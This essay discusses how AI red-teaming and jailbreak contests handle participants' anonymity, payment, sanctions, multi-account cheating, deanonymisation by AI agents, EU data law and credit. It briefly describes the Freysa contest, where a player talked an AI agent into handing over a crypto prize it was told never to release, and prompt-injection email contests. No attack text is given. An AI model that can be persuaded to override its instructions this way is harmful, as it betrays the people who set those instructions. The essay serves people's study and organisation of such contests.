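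People often care about only one of these audiences. Marta, the translator, may be happy for Gray Swan to know her name, as long as clients who search for it don't find jailbreaks. A researcher who fears that an AI company will close their account may worry more about the sponsor than about the public.

### Why people hide their names

Many participants have jobs, and a pseudonym may hide this side activity from their employers. But Gray Swan made entrants promise that nothing in a current or former employment arrangement conflicted with its terms, and that promise is false if there is a conflict, even if the employer never finds out. Participants whose employers don't object may still not want colleagues to read their jailbreaks out of context, since the text may be a convincing request for help with something horrible.

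Some people also stay anonymous because they fear lawsuits and account bans, especially if they test without clear permission. Harassment is also a risk. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) lists stalking and doxxing (exposing someone's identity online) among the threats to people who write under pseudonyms. A person known for breaking models might also attract criminals who want to buy the method.

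Governments can also be a threat. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have barred people from giving undisclosed flaws in network products to foreign organisations other than the product's supplier. It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as such a flaw, so a participant in China may not want to risk breaking the rules.

### Why organisers ask for names

An organiser can let people take part anonymously, but it is hard to pay them without knowing who they are. US organisers normally collect a tax form from winners that gives their legal name, address and usually a tax number. They also have to avoid paying people under sanctions, and US authorities can fine a company even for an accidental payment.

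Gray Swan's ban on participation from Iran, Syria and three other countries is a blunt way to reduce that risk. Its wording applies to where people take part from, so it seems to allow an Iranian living in Germany but exclude a German living in Iran. Such lists also need updating as sanctions change. For example, the United States ended its general sanctions programme on Syria in June 2025.

The Arena's minimum age of 18 also has a legal purpose. In many countries minors can cancel contracts, which could include the licence to use their attacks. But a tick box can't prove anyone's age, so an organiser may not discover that a winner is 16 until it asks for documents.

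OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and requires them to have an existing ChatGPT account. Vetting makes sense when success means obtaining dangerous answers about biology. But an affiliation is weak evidence of good intentions, and asking for one puts independent hackers at a disadvantage. A pseudonymous expert with an excellent public record would have to reveal a legal name to apply.

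### One person with many accounts

Gray Swan allowed each participant to register only once. Without such a rule, people could use extra accounts to get around any limit on what one person may win. Suppose an organiser pays $50 per successful attack, up to $1,000 per person, so that the money reaches more people. Daniel, the freelance tester, has 60 successes, so the cap reduces his winnings from $3,000 to $1,000. If he opens two more accounts and submits 20 successes from each of the three, he collects the full $3,000. If the prize fund is fixed, the extra $2,000 comes out of other people's winnings.

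Ranked prizes are also vulnerable to people who enter under several names. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) studies contests in which people take turns improving a shared solution. In its example, Alice makes two improvements of 5 points each and Carol makes one of 4. The top two participants win $600 and $400. If Alice enters each improvement under a different name, she takes both prizes and Carol gets nothing.

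They also replayed the prize rules of a real $20,000 contest on the records of one of its tracks. The winner of one period could have taken first and second prize with two accounts, for $9,600 instead of $6,000. (They don't suggest that anyone did this.)

Cheating could have been even easier in Gray Swan's 2025 challenge, because a participant didn't need to divide successes between accounts. Someone with 924 successes could have pasted the same texts into a second account and probably taken another of the top places. The $100 bonuses for the first 50 successful newcomers would also have been an incentive to open extra accounts. Gray Swan's minimum payout of $100 was a slight deterrent, since a person who spread small winnings over several accounts might have received no cash from any of them.

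A platform can compare winners' legal names and bank details before it pays them, but this catches people with several accounts only if they use their own identity for each one. Daniel, for example, could use his brother's for a second account. The check also misses two people who share one account, which can be profitable too. In the replay, one pair could have gained $3,286 by combining their work under one name.

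Another solution is a payment rule that makes extra accounts useless. Zanolini and Le favour paying for each improvement according to how far it raises the best score, whoever submits it. The equivalent in red teaming would be a fixed price for each new flaw, with no cap, ranking or newcomer bonus, so a hunter would earn the same with ten accounts as with one. However, the organiser could no longer spread the money among more people, and would have to recognise when two submissions used the same trick in different words.

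This is more complicated when a useless entry sometimes passes the test by luck. Zanolini and Le propose charging a fee for every submission. In their simulated contest, someone who submitted 100 worthless entries earned $6,172 on average when entry was free, and about nothing when each entry cost $61.78. Honest participants also paid fees, about $124 each out of average earnings of $1,005. A professional might accept that, but few people who play for fun would pay $60 to have one attack judged.

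### Paying someone who stays unnamed

The most practical arrangement is for participants to use a public pseudonym and give their legal identity only to the platform. The platform checks winners once and tells the sponsor only that they are adults who can legally be paid. Participants still have to trust the platform, which can suffer a data breach, receive a court order or be sold, as Lakera was to Check Point. A careful platform would store identity documents separately from the attacks and delete the documents once tax law no longer requires it to keep them.

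Paying through an intermediary, such as a bounty platform or a payment company, hides the winner's identity from the sponsor, but the intermediary then has to do the identity checks. This can still help participants, because someone who enters twenty contests gives their documents to one company instead of twenty.

If a winner gives the prize to a registered charity, the organiser can pay the charity directly and may need to know much less about the winner. Tax law may still treat the money as the winner's income if the winner chose the charity, so the challenge's rules should cover this. Donating the prize does little to help Daniel, who needs the money for rent.

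### Freysa

A contest in November 2024 paid a winner whom the public knew only as p0pular.eth. Freysa was an AI agent that controlled a prize in the cryptocurrency ether and had instructions never to give it away. Players paid to send it messages, and the first to talk it into a transfer would win. The organiser was anonymous as well: the founder was unknown, according to Sima (2024), in *Is humanity a weakness that AI cannot understand?*

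The first message to the Freysa AI agent cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more than the one before, up to $4,500, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024). At that rate, the price doubles about every 89 messages. The organiser put 70% of the fees into the prize. After 482 attempts by 195 players, p0pular.eth won $47,316.05.

Freysa could do without identity checks partly because extra accounts brought no obvious advantage. Only the first success won a prize, and a message cost the same whichever account sent it. But if nobody won, the rules generally gave a large share of the prize to the last person to send a message and split the rest among the other players. If that split was equal for each account, opening more accounts would have increased a player's share.

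By the end of the first game, one message cost $449.22, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*. The high fees scared people away, so the organiser lowered the maximum to $20 for the second game, which paid $12,920. A third game, with a $200 maximum, paid $20,843. Because losing players lost money as well as time, unlike in an ordinary challenge, the game looks more like gambling and could fall under gambling law.

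Cryptocurrency is also less anonymous than it seems. Anyone can see on the public ledger that the prize went to p0pular.eth's account and where it went next. An exchange that converts it into dollars will normally ask for identification. Tax and sanctions laws still apply. If an anonymous organiser refuses to pay, the players don't know whom to sue.

Some contests that charge entry fees also link accounts to people. On dev.fun, a platform where AI agents play poker for money, the fees help keep out fake accounts, and winners must also link their agent to an account on the social network X to get paid. Some of its contests allow one prize per owner and pass any further prize to the next person in the ranking. Linking an X account asks much less of entrants than showing a passport, but it is only a mild obstacle for a determined cheat because X accounts are easy to create.

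### Identifying people from their attacks

A pseudonym protects people less once an organiser publishes everything they wrote. The data from *LLMail-Inject*, Microsoft's email contest, replaces each team's name with an anonymous code, but the same code appears on all of a team's submissions, along with the time of each. The 402 teams made an average of about 1,150 submissions, which gives readers a lot of text to study.

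The times in the dataset could also unintentionally reveal which code belonged to which team. During the contest, a public leaderboard changed whenever a team solved a level, so anyone who had saved copies of it could match the changes to these times.

The attacks themselves can contain personal information. The organisers of another contest removed 7 of 4,750 attempts from their data for this reason (*APort Vault*, 2026). At the same rate, the 208,095 distinct texts in LLMail-Inject would include about 300 such cases. This estimate is rough because the contests differed, but it is a reason to be cautious about the LLMail-Inject paper's statement that its dataset contains no personal information.

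Many small clues can together identify a writer who gives no name or address, and AI has made it cheap to combine them. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their real identities, removed the direct identifiers, and had an AI agent search the web for each person. The agent correctly identified 226 of them and named the wrong person 25 times. Each profile cost $1 to $4. People who link their real names probably take less care to stay anonymous than someone like Pliny, so the success rate would be lower for most pseudonyms.

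Researchers have also linked names to records in a dataset whose participants had more reason to expect privacy. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with people about their use of AI at work, with some details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tried to identify the scientists in 24 interviews that mentioned published work. Li matched six interviews to specific publications, for less than 50 cents and in about four minutes each. *AgentDoxx* (2026) describes a later search of all 1,250 interviews, whose first pass linked 61 to named people with high confidence. Nobody has published the participants' true identities to check these matches against, so some may be wrong.

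When Li told Anthropic, the company replied that participants had consented to having their raw transcripts released, and called removing details "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had told some participants that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. People can agree to have their text published without agreeing to be identified as its author, so an organiser that publishes attacks should ask about each separately.

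Attack texts usually reveal less about the people who wrote them than an interview about work does, but their style may still identify the writer. Pliny told Latent Space about adding a "little signature" to prompts, which any regular reader would recognise even if a code number replaced Pliny's name.

Organisers can lower the risk by publishing dates instead of exact times, and by trying to identify the authors before release. They could also give each team a new code for every level. That would make it harder for researchers to keep one team's attacks from appearing in both the training and test data, so the organisers could publish a ready-made split.

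### What European law requires

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers information about identifiable people. It can also apply to American companies that offer services to people in the EU, so anyone running a contest open to Europeans has to consider it.

A 2025 judgment dealt with a situation similar to a contest. After a Spanish bank failed, an EU agency invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It then passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to its author. Coded comments could still be anonymous for a recipient that had no means of identifying the people who wrote them. But the agency knew who those people were, so it had to tell them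 about the recipient when it collected the comments. The case concerned the rules for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data the same way, as Baker Botts points out in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

This probably means Gray Swan has to tell Marta at sign-up if it will pass her attacks to AI companies and government institutes, even without her name. A record that a particular person wrote a trick email to a chatbot at a particular time, and succeeded after eleven failed attempts, is surely information about that person, even if the email itself isn't an opinion.

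The same dataset can therefore be personal data for Gray Swan and anonymous for a laboratory that receives it. The EU's data protection board takes the same view in draft guidelines, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). It is harder to argue that a publicly released dataset is anonymous, because anyone online could try to identify the people in it with an AI search that costs a few dollars.

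If the data is personal, the organiser needs a legal basis for using it, such as consent, and shouldn't keep more than it needs. Participants can ask for a copy of their data, object to its use or request its deletion, although the law limits some of these rights for scientific research. An organiser that has to delete an attack it published must also take reasonable steps to notify others who are using it, which is difficult when thousands of strangers have downloaded the file.

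These rules may change, because the EU is negotiating a reform of its digital laws. But White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the present definition of personal data.

### Credit

Some participants want recognition rather than anonymity. A leaderboard gives them public credit quickly, but only while the platform keeps it online. A certificate is easier to show to an employer. An acknowledgement in a paper lasts longer, and authorship counts most in a research career.

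Microsoft's contest rules offered no credit for the use of an entry beyond what they described. Yet *LLMail-Inject* includes among its authors people who submitted award-winning attacks, and lists their universities and companies. Five top teams also wrote accounts of their strategies for the paper, which is much closer to ordinary authorship than writing a successful email. Most of the 839 participants are not authors.

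By contrast, the paper by Dziemian and colleagues lists authors who work for Gray Swan, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American government institutes, although the attacks came from the participants.

A 2026 contest at Stanford University is more generous with credit. Participants write software that predicts whether an AI system answered a question correctly. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* promises to include every submitting team in a collective author group and to list top teams by name. This may be too generous, because the contest page's example of a "complete, valid submission" predicts 50% for every question, so a team could apparently join the author group with a few lines of code.

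For attack contests, a list of contributors seems fairer than authorship for all. It could include everyone whose attack entered the benchmark, under whatever name they prefer. People who also explain their method or help analyse the results could become authors if they are willing to take responsibility for the paper.

Authorship doesn't strictly require a legal name. In 1908 William Gosset, who worked for the Guinness brewery, published a statistical test as "Student" because Guinness restricted what its staff could publish. But a contest may still require names. Stanford's requires each team member's name, affiliation and accounts at registration, and the top ten teams must publish their code to appear in the final ranking.

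A pseudonymous participant can earn a reputation, as Pliny has, but can't easily use it to get a job or a visa without giving up the pseudonym. An anonymous person without a lasting name can't build a reputation. Platforms could help by confirming results privately. If Marta applied for a job, she could send the employer a link showing that she owned a certain account and finished in the top fifty, while the public leaderboard still showed only her username. Cryptocurrency users can already do something similar. For example, p0pular.eth could prove control of the winning account by signing a message with its secret key.

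A participant who signs an NDA like those in the biology bounties may lose even this private credit, and can hardly be an author of a paper about the attack.

### When the sponsor is anonymous

Participants often don't know whose model they are attacking. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participant a different random set of model names and listed the models alphabetically by those names. The first model in the list was the default, so it was effectively random too. They wanted to avoid selection bias, since participants might otherwise favor models that were famous or thought to be weak. Giving each person different names also makes it less useful to tell others which model is easy. The method seems to have worked fairly well, since most models had between 130 and 160 participants each.

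GSMA enforces the secrecy more strictly. Under its rules, a participant who tries to identify a model's owner will be disqualified and disconnected at once. This rule protects companies from embarrassment as well as bias, but it could also punish someone for innocently asking a chatbot who made it.

Hiding the models' names prevents participants from choosing which companies they help. Someone who objects to a company's conduct may unknowingly improve its product. A participant might also have a contract that forbids testing a certain company's models, and can't honestly promise to have no conflict without knowing whether that company is involved. An organiser can avoid both problems by listing all participating companies before sign-up, without saying which model belongs to which company, and revealing the models' names when the contest ends.
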